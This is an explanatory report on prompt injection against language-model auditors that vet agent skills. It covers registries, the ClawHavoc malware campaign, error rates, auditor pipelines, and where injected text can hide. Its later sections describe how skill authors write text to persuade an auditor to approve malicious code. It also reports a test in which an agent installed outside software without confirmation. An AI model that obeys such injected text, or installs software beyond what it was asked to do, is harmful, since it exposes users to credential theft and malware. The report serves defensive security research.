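# Prompt injection against AI agents that audit third-party skills

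## Agent skills, and why AI models are asked to vet them

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code and data, that adds an ability to an AI agent. The agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools to run commands, edit files and call online services. A skill might cover how to fill in PDF forms or how a particular company releases software. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

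Anyone can publish a skill on a registry, a public site such as ClawHub or skills.sh where other people find and install skills. Increasingly, the job of deciding whether a stranger's skill is safe falls to an auditor, which is a language model, with the software around it, that reads the skill and returns a verdict. Someone who writes a malicious skill can therefore word it to persuade the auditor that it is safe.

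### What a skill contains

A skill is stored as a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a short header. The header gives the skill's name and a description, up to 1,024 characters long, of what it does and when to use it. The text below the header (the body) holds the instructions, in whatever form the author likes. Authors may add scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or lookup tables. Most skills are just prose. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found at least one script in 44.1% of ClawHub skills, but in only 11.8% to 15.7% of those they collected from skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and the code-hosting site GitHub.

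At startup, the agent's software loads the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. This takes up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). If the model judges a skill relevant to the user's request, it reads all of SKILL.md. It opens the reference documents only when a task needs them.

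An agent can run a skill's script without reading it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) presents this as an efficiency, since a script can extract the form fields from a PDF without either the script or the PDF taking up room in the model's input. Li and colleagues point out a drawback: the model receives only the script's output, so it acts on a result without seeing what produced it. An auditor therefore has to read files that the user's agent, which would install and follow the skill, may run without reading. The auditor also has to check the skill's description carefully, because it is in the system prompt from the moment of installation, even if the agent never uses the skill.

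Skill code runs with the agent's authority, which on a personal computer is often the user's own. According to the security company Snyk, skills on OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent that ClawHub serves, inherit privileges including shell access, permission to read and write files, and credentials stored in environment variables. A skill's access depends on the product. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) on Anthropic's API, but with full local privileges under Claude Code unless the user turns on its isolation modes. A skill's author can list in the header the tools it may use, but products don't have to enforce the list. Claude Code applies it when authorising tool use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it.

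A user's one-time approval of a skill also applies to every later session. Li and colleagues note that if the author changes the files afterwards, the approval still covers the new version.

### Registries and ClawHavoc

ClawHub hosts skills itself, while skills.sh indexes skills stored in other people's code repositories. Both grew very fast. ClawHub held 2,857 skills at the start of February 2026, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) counted 67,453 on 31 May. Skills.sh listed 86,800 in early March, and *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) reports over 1.3 million on 18 October.

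In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub. Around the end of January, the security company Koi (2026) audited every skill on the site and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 apparently came from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The audit was already partly an AI audit, since Koi researcher Oren Yomtov worked with an OpenClaw agent and validated each finding.

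The attackers disguised these skills as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and similar tools. The professional-looking documentation had a prerequisites section that told users to install a helper program before using the skill, and that program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent by the month and which copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By mid-February Koi's count had risen to 824 malicious skills, in a registry that had grown past 10,700. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, covers ClawHub's whole history up to 5 February and reports 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677.

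Later campaigns moved to other registries. In July 2026, attackers on skills.sh cloned real skills under similar names and collected developers' credentials. One family of these skills passed 1.7 million installs, though Zenity, the company that found the campaign, cautions that this figure is total downloads, not distinct victims (The Next Web, *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*). The hosting platforms took the listings down within twelve hours of hearing about them, but people who had already downloaded the skills still had their copies, since a skill is a set of plain files and the format has no way to recall them.

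### How many skills are malicious

Published figures run from 0.16% to nearly half, mostly because researchers and registries are counting different things.

Two studies with overlapping authors show how much the definition matters. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned skills from the registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com for 14 risky patterns and labelled a skill "vulnerable" if it matched any of them. They acknowledge that the label covers deliberate malice, careless coding, and habits that could enable harm, such as overly broad file access.

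Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, went back to the same two registries a month later and applied a much stricter standard. To count as malicious, a skill had to show a harmful behaviour such as credential theft, and its implementation had to indicate intent. Pattern matching narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate in a sealed container stocked with fake credentials and watched its network traffic and system calls. In these tests, 762 candidates showed some warning sign, and the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious after manual review. That count is best read as a minimum, because they never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

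In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk report the share of skills in one sample with at least one "Critical" finding from their scanner (prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download) and the much smaller share that they confirmed by hand. Koc and colleagues published ClawHub's own verdicts, which come from a language model and have no human labels. *MalSkills* (2026) reports the results of running a detector across seven registries and then checking by hand what it flagged.

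| Study | Sample | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills, two registries, December 2025 | Any of 14 risky patterns, malicious or not | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills, same two registries, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour in a sandbox, plus signs of intent | 0.16% |
| Koi | 2,857 skills, all of ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | Malicious, after a researcher's check | 11.9% |
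| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, February 2026 | At least one Critical scanner finding | 13.4% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Same sample | Malicious, after a manual check | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 skills, seven registries | Malicious, after a manual check of 620 flagged skills | 0.27% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills, ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | Automated verdict of "malicious" | 0.3% |
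| Koc and colleagues | Same sample | Automated verdict of "suspicious" | 37.8% |

Even the hand-checked rows differ. Koi and Snyk examined the same registry within days of each other, but Koi confirmed 341 malicious skills and Snyk confirmed 76. Part of the gap is probably because the Snyk team did not have time to review every skill their detectors flagged, as they acknowledge in their *Technical Report* (2026). Timing also matters, because a few prolific attackers can change the percentage a lot. A single actor accounts for 54.1% of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and the benchmark *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes most of its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. Outside the weeks of ClawHavoc, manually checked counts put the malicious share well under 1%.

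The registries' own scanners flag far more than that. Holzbauer and colleagues found flag rates of 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They then took 2,887 flagged cases in which the skill belonged to a GitHub project, and checked whether its behaviour made sense in that project. Only 15 of these, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The check doesn't cover skills without a project, such as one an attacker might upload straight to ClawHub. Belonging to a respectable project is also limited evidence that a skill is safe, because the same researchers found seven abandoned repositories, with 121 skills depending on them, that an outsider could take over. Still, most of what these scanners flag is probably harmless.

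### Why the auditor is a model

Antivirus engines mostly look for traces of known malware, which plain English instructions don't contain. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by VirusTotal, a service that runs files past dozens of antivirus engines, describes a ClawHub skill named "Yahoo Finance" that none of the engines flagged. The skill's archive held almost no code, but its setup directions led the user to download and run a program from an untrusted source. Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash identified those directions as the problem when VirusTotal gave it the skill.

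Antivirus is still useful where a skill does bundle bad code. Of the 206 skills with a "malicious" verdict in the data from Koc and colleagues, VirusTotal's engines had flagged 150. (The model that produced the verdicts had VirusTotal's results in front of it, so the figure somewhat flatters the engines.)

People can read prose, but there are too few of them to vet every skill. By early February 2026, people were publishing several hundred new skills a day. Liu, Wang and colleagues spent two person-months annotating 500 skills. At that pace, one person would need more than 400 years to get through the October catalogue of skills.sh. Even at five minutes per skill, it would take over 50 working years. Registries therefore automate the work, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the ClawHub data. Individual users are in a similar position. Anthropic advises them to read the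 bundled files before using skills from less-trusted sources, and someone who already has an agent can ask it to do the reading.

### Indirect prompt injection and its two victims

An indirect prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads for its task, with the aim of changing what the model does or concludes. For example, a person might ask a model to summarise a web page with a soup recipe on it, where the page's author has added a line asking any AI reader to end its summary with the word "pineapple". If the summary ends in "pineapple", the injection has worked. It is indirect because the author reaches the model only through the page.

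This works because a language model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the recipe as one sequence of tokens, and computes its answer from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the parts different weight. That helps, but the model learns this separation in training, and no mechanism guarantees it.

Li and colleagues compare the situation with a similar problem in databases. Programmers can solve that problem by sending commands and user data through separate channels, so that the database never runs data as a command, but skills have only one channel for both.

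The user's agent is the obvious victim. It is supposed to follow the skill, so it can't protect itself by ignoring instructions in the file. It would have to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones, with little more to go on than the author's description of the skill's purpose. Of the 76 malicious skills that the Snyk team confirmed, 91% triggered their detector for prompt injection, which looks for hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose. Not every malicious skill needs prompt injection. A script can steal files without influencing any model, and much of ClawHavoc consisted of tricking people into installing malware themselves.

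An auditor, by contrast, should treat every line of a skill as evidence about what the skill would do, not as an order to follow. But a skill consists of instructions, so the auditor can't treat commands as suspicious in themselves, and a sentence written to sway its verdict sits among many ordinary ones. If that sentence works, the auditor does nothing visibly wrong. It returns "safe", and the damage happens later, on the machine of whoever trusted the verdict. That can be a great many people when the auditor belongs to a registry. Attackers have begun to plan for inspection. In October 2026 VirusTotal, the company behind the Yahoo Finance example, published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), a follow-up to its analysis of 35,878 submitted skills.

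### Three rates

An auditor's detection rate is the share of malicious or vulnerable samples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless samples it flags. Neither rate is enough to judge an auditor by itself, since an auditor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

When malicious skills are rare, an auditor's output is usable only if its false positive rate is low. If 30 of 10,000 skills are malicious, close to the 0.3% in the ClawHub data, an auditor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 27 malicious skills and about 500 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in twenty is real. The false positive rate is also hard to measure in a real registry, because nobody knows how many of its skills are harmless. *MalSkills* could not compute one for this reason, and reports only that the 220 skills it flagged but did not confirm made up about 0.15%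 of everything it scanned.

The attack success rate is the share of samples flagged without the added text that the auditor approves once the text is added. If the attackers in the example add a persuasive comment to all 30 malicious skills, and the auditor now approves 9 of the 27 it had caught, the attack success rate is 9 out of 27, or 33%, and the detection rate drops from 90% to 60%. The attack success rate leaves out the three skills the auditor missed from the start, so it can make a poor auditor look robust. An auditor that catches only the three most blatant skills, and keeps flagging them whatever text is added, has an attack success rate of zero even though it approves the other 27.

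## How an auditor turns a skill into a verdict

An auditor is mostly ordinary software. It gathers a skill's files, selects and shortens what the model will read, places that material in a prompt, and converts the model's reply into a label that a registry or a user acts on. The skill's author can influence almost every step.

Auditors in real use arrange the work differently. In early 2026, ClawHub started using Code Insight, VirusTotal's AI analysis service. Based on its verdicts, the OpenClaw project automatically approved "benign" skills, put a warning on "suspicious" ones and blocked downloads of "malicious" ones. ClawHub's own auditor, ClawScan, now gives the final verdict, using a language model to assess the skill together with the results of other scanners. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, VirusTotal now contributes "malware telemetry", alongside NVIDIA's SkillSpector and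 A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab.

Anyone can also run SkillSpector, or the networking company Cisco's skill-scanner, on their own computer. Both start with static analysis, which examines files by fixed rules without running them. The current SkillSpector looks for 68 patterns in 17 categories, according to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, and can add a language model that compares a skill's stated purpose with what its code appears to do. The model is also optional in version 2.0.11 of Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, where it needs an API key. Someone who runs either tool without setting up a model gets only static analysis.

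### Collecting, choosing and shortening the files

In ClawHub's original process, the registry computed a hash of each uploaded skill, a fingerprint that changes if any byte of the files changes. It looked up the hash in VirusTotal's collection and uploaded the skill for analysis if there was no match or no earlier AI analysis, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. The skill's author decides what to include in the upload. The ClawHavoc skills, for example, told users to fetch a helper program from outside the package. An auditor that collects only the package sees the link and the instruction to follow it, but not the malware. If it doesn't find the instruction suspicious, it issues a clean report on files that are harmless by themselves.

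The auditor then has to choose which files to read, and different parts of the same tool may read different ones. Cisco's static rules cover all files, its data-flow analysis covers Python files, and its language model covers SKILL.md and the scripts. By that description, the model doesn't read reference documents, which get only pattern matching, even though the user's agent may later open and follow them. According to its README, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* can't read text inside images or analyse compiled or encrypted code, and it may miss patterns in languages other than English. A skill's author chooses its file types and language, and so partly decides what the auditor reads. A failure here usually leaves the evidence incomplete without producing an error message.

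ClawHub closes one such gap by rejecting any skill that contains packaged Python bytecode (Python code already translated into a form that people can't easily read). Version 0.2.1 of A.I.G can't inspect this bytecode, so ClawHub will reject these skills until Tencent ships a fix. This inconveniences some honest authors, but the alternative is to approve code that one of the scanners can't inspect.

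Long skills also have to fit into the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a public skill-evaluation leaderboard whose software prioritizes the instructions when a skill is too long, on the grounds that most of the danger is in the prose. The software logs each cut so a reviewer can find the affected evaluations later. *SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) limited inputs to 8,192 tokens and dropped the rest. Most skills fit easily, since the median in its main training set was 1,367 tokens. But a skill's author controls the length of the file and the order of its contents, and if the software drops the end without recording it, the verdict will look the same as one based on the whole file.

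### Building the prompt and calling the model

The prompt in SkillVetBench has four parts. The first gives the model's role and task, and the second gives the scoring rules. The third is the skill, with tags that mark its instructions, code, configuration and tool declarations. The fourth specifies the answer format. The skill's author writes the third part, which is often the longest, and the operator writes the other three.

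Operators try to make the model treat a skill's text only as material to audit. NVIDIA includes wording in SkillSpector's prompt that is meant to stop a malicious skill from manipulating the analysis, and Huang and colleagues marked every skill as untrusted in their requests. When this fails, the model treats a sentence from the skill as guidance from the operator, or accepts the skill author's claim as fact. Hossain and colleagues list prompt injection against the judge among the unsolved weaknesses of their system.

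A developer can also divide the reading among several steps. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first runs fixed rules over the whole package to collect security-relevant behaviours, each with its location and supporting lines. A small language model then reads SKILL.md and infers the skill's purpose and the capabilities it would require. Finally, the model compares the observed behaviours with the expected ones. This improved the combined score for precision and detection in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark, compared with giving the same small models the whole job in a single prompt. However, the model still infers the purpose from a description supplied by the skill's author, so the auditor's expectations depend on what the author says the skill does. In the paper's example, network access and command execution are expected in a deployment skill but not in one that processes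 documents.

Models usually generate text by sampling, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Hossain and colleagues use a low sampling temperature, which reduces this variation without removing it. Cisco offers an option to run the model several times and keep only the findings that appear in a majority of runs. This reduces chance errors but helps much less against persuasive text in the skill, because that text is part of the input in every run.

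### From the model's answer to a decision

Auditors typically ask for the answer as JSON, a structured format that software can read, but some evaluations don't produce a usable answer. Of 1,299 evaluations on the SkillVetBench leaderboard, 79 (6.1%) ended in an error, from causes such as malformed skills or timeouts. A skill's author has some control over this, since the author decides how large and how well-formed the files are. The consequences depend on how the software treats the failure. OpenClaw has separate statuses for an audit that hasn't finished and one that could not be completed. Koc and colleagues' study of ClawHub's scanners counted an error or a missing result as "not positive". That is reasonable when measuring how often scanners agree, but a registry that approved skills on the same basis would let through any skill that crashed a scanner.

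A correctly formatted answer can also be wrong. In SkillVetBench, the judge filled in a field to say that attackers were already exploiting a desktop-automation skill called windows-control. The judge reads files but doesn't run them or search for incidents, so it had no basis for this claim. The leaderboard does use ordinary code to calculate severity scores, applying a standard formula to categories the model picks, such as "high impact".

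Next the software combines the model's assessment with the rule-based findings. Under the scoring scheme in NVIDIA's README, a Critical finding adds 50 points, a High one 25, a Medium one 10 and a Low one 5, and the total is multiplied by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. A skill that scores above 50 gets the recommendation "do not install". A prose-only skill with a single Critical finding therefore scores 50 and gets "caution", while a skill with scripts and the same finding scores 65 and gets "do not install".

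SkillSpector's model stage also removes findings that it classifies as false alarms, which according to NVIDIA raises precision (the share of findings that are correct) to about 87%. Cisco's optional "meta-analyzer" does something similar. On ClawHub, ClawScan receives static analysis results as background information, and those results can't block a skill by themselves. These designs reduce false alarms, but they also let a language model override the rules' findings. A skill's author may be able to write text that convinces the model to dismiss a correct finding, which wouldn't work on a fixed rule.

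The operator can't easily avoid this by requiring the scanners to agree. In ClawHub's data from May 2026, Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of the skills flagged by static analysis, VirusTotal or SkillSpector were flagged by only one of the three. The tools check for different things. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawScan rated suspicious but only 14 of the 206 it rated malicious, most of which VirusTotal's engines had caught. Requiring two scanners to agree would discard most warnings, including many useful ones. ClawScan also reads context supplied by the publisher, who can therefore offer an explanation at this stage too.

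The last step is acting on the result. ClawHub shows a status ("pass", "review", "warn" or "malicious") and a separate risk level that describes how much power the skill would have if used as intended. A publishing tool can get "review" and "medium" without being malicious. NVIDIA recommends blocking a release with Critical or High findings until the developer fixes them or someone formally accepts them. Cisco's tool can stop a software build at a severity level that the user chooses. Its programming interface reports a skill as safe if it has no High or Critical findings, even if it has several Medium ones.

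A correct verdict doesn't protect a user whose agent never receives it. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), the companion paper to SkillVetBench, reports a test of a skill named "update", presented as a daily update checker. VirusTotal and OpenClaw's scanner had both marked it as suspicious. The researchers installed it in a sandbox with Claude Sonnet as the agent and asked for a routine version check. Without asking for confirmation, the agent fetched outside content and tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed only because the sandbox didn't grant administrator rights.

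### The verdict as a function

A short formula makes it easier to say what an attacker changes. Write the verdict as

v = M(p, c, t)

where M is the model, p the operator's instructions, c the code, and t the text around the code, such as comments and documentation. Suppose M(p, c, t) = "unsafe". The attacker looks for a different text t′ for which M(p, c, t′) = "safe". The code c stays exactly as harmful as it was, so whoever installs the skill suffers the same damage. The attack success rate measures how often this works.

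In a skill, some prose belongs with the code. An instruction for the user's agent to upload a private key is as harmful as a script that does it. In practice, a sentence is part of c if removing it would change the agent's behavior, and t is whatever remains. The description in the header is a borderline case, because an auditor reads it to learn what the skill is for, but it also affects when the user's agent uses the skill.

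Deleting t and showing the model only c would remove information the auditor needs. OpenClaw describes ClawHub's main question as whether a skill's name, summary, permissions and contents fit together. Reading a server's access keys is normal for a server administration skill but alarming in a recipe finder. Without a description, an auditor would have to flag both or approve both. Ideally, the auditor would use t as evidence of what the skill is supposed to do, but never as evidence of what c does. Nothing in a single prompt guarantees that the model will maintain this distinction.

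The formula describes only what reaches the model. If the harmful part of c is in a file the auditor skipped or in text it cut off, the skill's author doesn't need to influence the model.

### Accuracy when nobody attacks the auditor

Huang and colleagues provide the best comparison of commercial models. They tested models on two samples from *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which merges public collections into 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. The first sample has 1,500 malicious and 447 benign skills, with attack families that don't appear in the training data. The second has 839 malicious and 545 benign skills from three sources that are also absent from the training data. The researchers did not train the commercial models on the benchmark, so for those models the samples are simply two different sets of skills.

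Each model read SKILL.md, up to the length limit, and returned a yes-or-no verdict with a probability. The researchers counted a skill as flagged if the probability was at least 0.5. They compared the models with SkillSpector, used as a static scanner, and with SkillScreen, their own small model trained on about 7,000 labelled skills.

| Auditor | Detection rate, first sample | False positive rate, first sample | Detection rate, second sample | False positive rate, second sample |
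|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight labelled examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 60.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 71.1% | 1.3% | 33.7% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.1% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 21.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.9% | 2.9% | 28.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 2.5% | 23.0% | 0.9% |
| SkillSpector, static | 10.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |

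Apart from Grok, the commercial models rarely flag harmless skills, but they miss between an eighth and three quarters of the malicious ones. Adding eight examples to the prompt helped GPT-5.5 considerably, but extra reasoning did not. Lowering the threshold to catch more malicious skills doesn't work well either. The models' stated probabilities take only 13 to 60 distinct values, which leaves few possible thresholds. On the first sample, every commercial model had to flag at least 87% of the harmless skills to catch 99% of the malicious ones, while SkillScreen flagged 22.6% at the same detection rate.

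Part of the shortfall arises because some labels depend on code outside SKILL.md that the models weren't given. That can't explain most of it, because SkillScreen used the same text and detected 346 of the 419 malicious skills that GPT-5.5 missed in the first sample. However, a trained model like SkillScreen may partly learn what malicious entries in these collections tend to look like. The second sample includes skills made from one template, in which the benign and malicious versions differ only in their commands. SkillScreen flagged all 90 benign versions, while GPT-5.5 read the commands and flagged none.

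Hossain and colleagues' results look far better. Their judge flagged all 78 malicious skills in the test set and none of the 22 benign ones. Several differences help explain the gap.

The two teams count detections differently. SkillVetBench labeled 72 of the 78 malicious skills "suspicious" and only 6 "malicious", and counted both labels as detections. Huang and colleagues instead asked whether a skill was malicious. The "suspicious" label has a much lower threshold, and ClawScan gives it to more than a third of the skills on ClawHub.

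The benign skills in SkillVetBench were also easy to classify. The companion paper defines them as skills that show none of its risk indicators, which include unchecked installation of packages at run time and instructions to use administrator rights. Many honest skills do these things, and an auditor is most likely to flag those skills by mistake. There were also only 22 benign skills, so by the team's own calculation, a perfect result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 15%. For the malicious skills, the same calculation allows a miss rate of about 5%.

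Other figures from the same group are hard to reconcile with a perfect score. Four judge models tested on the same skills flagged between 35% (Mixtral-8x7B) and 95% (Qwen2.5-32B) of them as vulnerable. If Qwen flagged 95 of all 100 skills, at least 17 of those were benign. If the 95% refers only to the malicious skills, Qwen missed about four. "Vulnerable" may be defined differently from the verdict, which would remove the contradiction but make the two results incomparable. The summary table also lists a precision of 0.96 for SkillVetBench, but precision would be 1 if there were no false positives.

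The companion paper's baseline, a language model with a plain prompt, is closer to the method of Huang and colleagues. Its counts by category add up to 46 of 69 malicious skills caught (67%) and 3 of 22 benign ones flagged. These totals leave out nine memory-poisoning skills, for which the paper gives no counts for this baseline. SkillSieve, a system in which several models debate a skill, caught 56 of the 69. The baseline's 67% is close to GPT-5.5's 72.1% in the first sample, which suggests that SkillVetBench's perfect score comes more from its scoring method than from unusually easy malicious skills. The figures from Huang and colleagues are the safer guide for planning, although they apply to one prompt and to models that read only SKILL.md.

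Auditing skills is fairly cheap. Huang and colleagues paid between $4.30 and $8.80 per 1,000 skills for GPT-5.5 and Grok, and about a dollar for the smaller models. At the GPT-5.5 and Grok rates, one pass over the SKILL.md files of ClawHub's 67,453 skills would cost roughly $300 to $600.

### False alarms on skills about security

A skill that teaches an agent to recognise prompt injection will probably quote some injection phrases. A rule that matches those words can't distinguish a quotation in a warning from a command. SkillSpector has a High-severity pattern for commands to ignore safety constraints, worth 25 points. If the scanner counts each match separately, a harmless guide with three quoted examples scores 75 and gets a "do not install" verdict.

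A language model can use context to tell a warning from an instruction, and the available measurements suggest that good models usually do. The second sample from Huang and colleagues has 455 benign skills that describe security tools. Not all of these skills quote injection phrases, but they share much of the vocabulary. GPT-5.5 flagged 1.1% of them, SkillScreen flagged between 17% and 30% depending on the training run, and ModernBERT, another trained model, flagged 46%. GPT-5.5 had an advantage because its prompt included an instruction to distinguish malicious behaviour from authorised security work.

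ClawHub (2026) displays a "benign" verdict from Code Insight on a skill that scans other skills for malicious code. The explanation describes the skill's modules for detecting credential theft as part of a legitimate security tool. ClawScan, using GPT-5 mini, rated another security skill, Claw Secure Auditor, "suspicious". According to the explanation, the skill's documentation claimed an integration with VirusTotal and asked for an API key, but its code only ran local checks and exempted itself from them. This mismatch between claims and code is a better reason for concern than the presence of alarming words.

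If an auditor excuses dangerous-looking content because it appears in a security tool, malicious authors have a reason to present their skills as security tools. The operator therefore has to consider missed attacks as well as false alarms when setting the rule for quoted phrases.

### What the error rates mean in a registry

In a registry of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, an auditor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate correctly flags 90 skills, wrongly flags 495, and approves 10 malicious ones. If persuasive text cuts the detection rate to 60%, the auditor approves 40 malicious skills. The total number of flags only drops from 585 to 555, because most are false alarms, so an operator who watches the daily total would hardly notice.

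The same calculation with the measured rates from Huang and colleagues gives the following.

| Auditor | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are right | Malicious skills approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, no attack | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Example, under attack | 60 | 495 | 11% | 40 |
| GPT-5.5, first sample | 72 | 69 | 51% | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 with eight examples, first sample | 88 | 248 | 26% | 12 |
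| GPT-5.5, second sample | 43 | 89 | 33% | 57 |
| SkillScreen, set for 99% detection | 99 | 2,079 | 4.5% | 1 |

The last row assumes a false positive rate of 21%, which Huang and colleagues use in their estimate. They recommend SkillScreen as a first filter that sends skills to human reviewers. At five minutes per skill, those reviewers would need about 180 hours to check the skills it flags, compared with 12 hours for the skills that GPT-5.5 flags on the first sample. The extra work would catch 27 more malicious skills.

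All these figures assume that 1% of the skills are malicious. If the true share is 0.3%, as in ClawScan's verdicts on ClawHub, the number of false alarms hardly changes, but the number of correct flags falls by more than two thirds.

### What a clean verdict covers

A clean verdict applies only to what the auditor read. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on 200 malicious skills from their test data. When they moved the harmful commands out of SKILL.md into a separate script and made the remaining prose neutral, SkillScreen's detection rate at its default threshold fell from 96.6% to 67.5%. Any auditor that reads only SKILL.md has the same weakness. Reading the whole package would close that gap but would still miss whatever the skill downloads later and whatever depends on conditions at run time. Cisco warns users that a scan without findings "does not guarantee that a skill is secure,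 benign, or free of vulnerabilities".

A verdict also applies to only one version. ClawHub shows VirusTotal's result for the hash of the files, so installation software can check that it is installing the same files the auditor examined. In its original process, ClawHub also rescanned every active skill daily to catch any that had turned malicious since approval. With a daily scan, users can still install a changed skill for up to a day before the next scan. The scan also can't detect a change on an outside server that the skill contacts, because the skill's files and their hash stay the same.

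The verdict on the same files can change when the operator switches models. Hossain and colleagues therefore record which model produced each verdict and repeat the evaluation whenever the skill or the model changes.

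## Known forms of indirect prompt injection

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that when an application lets a model read web pages, emails and documents, the people who write those texts can instruct the model too. They called this indirect prompt injection, because researchers had until then mostly assumed that injections came from the user. Greshake's team tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in the page's HTML comments, which browsers don't display, and Bing Chat followed them, often for the rest of the conversation. Text that its filters blocked when a user typed it got through when it came from a page.

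Most of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations made the model do something beyond its assigned task, such as coaxing a user into revealing their real name. In others, the injected text corrupted the task itself, as when Bing Chat gave a wrong summary of its search results. An attack on an auditor also corrupts the task. Greshake and colleagues listed spam detection and other automated defences among the possible targets.

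### Evidence and attacks on the judgement

Suppose a skill for editing presentations includes a step that uploads every finished file to a stranger's server. That step is an injection aimed at the user's agent. An auditor should treat it as evidence and report it, just as it would report a script that did the same thing. If the skill's file also contains a sentence assuring reviewers that the upload is harmless, that sentence does nothing to the user but is meant to influence the auditor's judgement. In the formula v = M(p, c, t), the upload step belongs to c and the text addressed to reviewers belongs to t.

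The auditor can fail in two ways here. It might miss the upload step, perhaps because it never opened the right file, and more thorough reading would fix that. Or it might understand the step but approve the skill anyway because of the sentence beside it. More thorough reading doesn't necessarily help then, because the auditor will read the persuasive sentence thoroughly too. But if the auditor recognises that the text is aimed at reviewers, it can also treat the text as evidence against the skill, since an honest author rarely needs to tell an auditor what to conclude.

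Whether a sentence counts as an injection depends on the reader's task. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document that says where to send a completed report. That line is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but it is only content to report if the user asked for a summary. The text's role also depends on how the software presents it to the agent. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) reports that the agent framework DB-GPT adds a loaded skill's text to the agent's own prompt before the agent processes the user's message, whereas an auditor receives the same text as material to examine.

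This separation disappears when someone asks their own agent to vet a skill before installing it. That agent may have a shell and access to the user's files, so an injection written for the user's agent could take effect before the agent reaches a verdict. An auditor that can only return a label has no tools for the injection to misuse.

### Where the text sits

An injection can affect only a model that reads it, and the user's agent and the auditor often read different parts of a skill.

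| Place | When the user's agent reads it | Whether an auditor reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the header | In every session after installation | Almost always |
| Body of SKILL.md | When the skill seems relevant to a request | Almost always, unless the software cuts a long file |
| Reference document | When a task needs it | Only if the auditor covers the whole package |
| Code comment | Only if the agent opens the script | If the auditor reads scripts |
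| File name | When the agent lists the folder | If the prompt includes the names of the files |
| Image | If the agent opens it and the model can read images | Only if the auditor can read images |
| Output of a script | When the script runs | No, unless the auditor runs the script |
| Web page | When the agent follows a link | Only if the auditor fetches the page too |

Code comments are a poor place for instructions to the user's agent, which can run a script without opening it. An auditor that reads scripts does see the comments, so they suit an author who wants to influence the auditor. (Greshake and colleagues also placed injections in comments to influence GitHub Copilot's code suggestions. This worked, but much less well inside larger applications.)

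Text in images, script output and web pages can reach the user's agent without reaching the auditor. Such text can't persuade the auditor, but the auditor is missing evidence. In the staged injections that Greshake and colleagues describe, a short instruction makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. As with the ClawHavoc downloads, an auditor that reads only the package sees just the first stage.

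### How the text is concealed

The length of a skill file is often enough to hide an injection written in plain text. The longest skill in one benchmark has 253,002 characters, and few users would read all of it before installing. Any auditor can also read plain text, so an author who wants to influence the auditor has little reason to disguise the injection.

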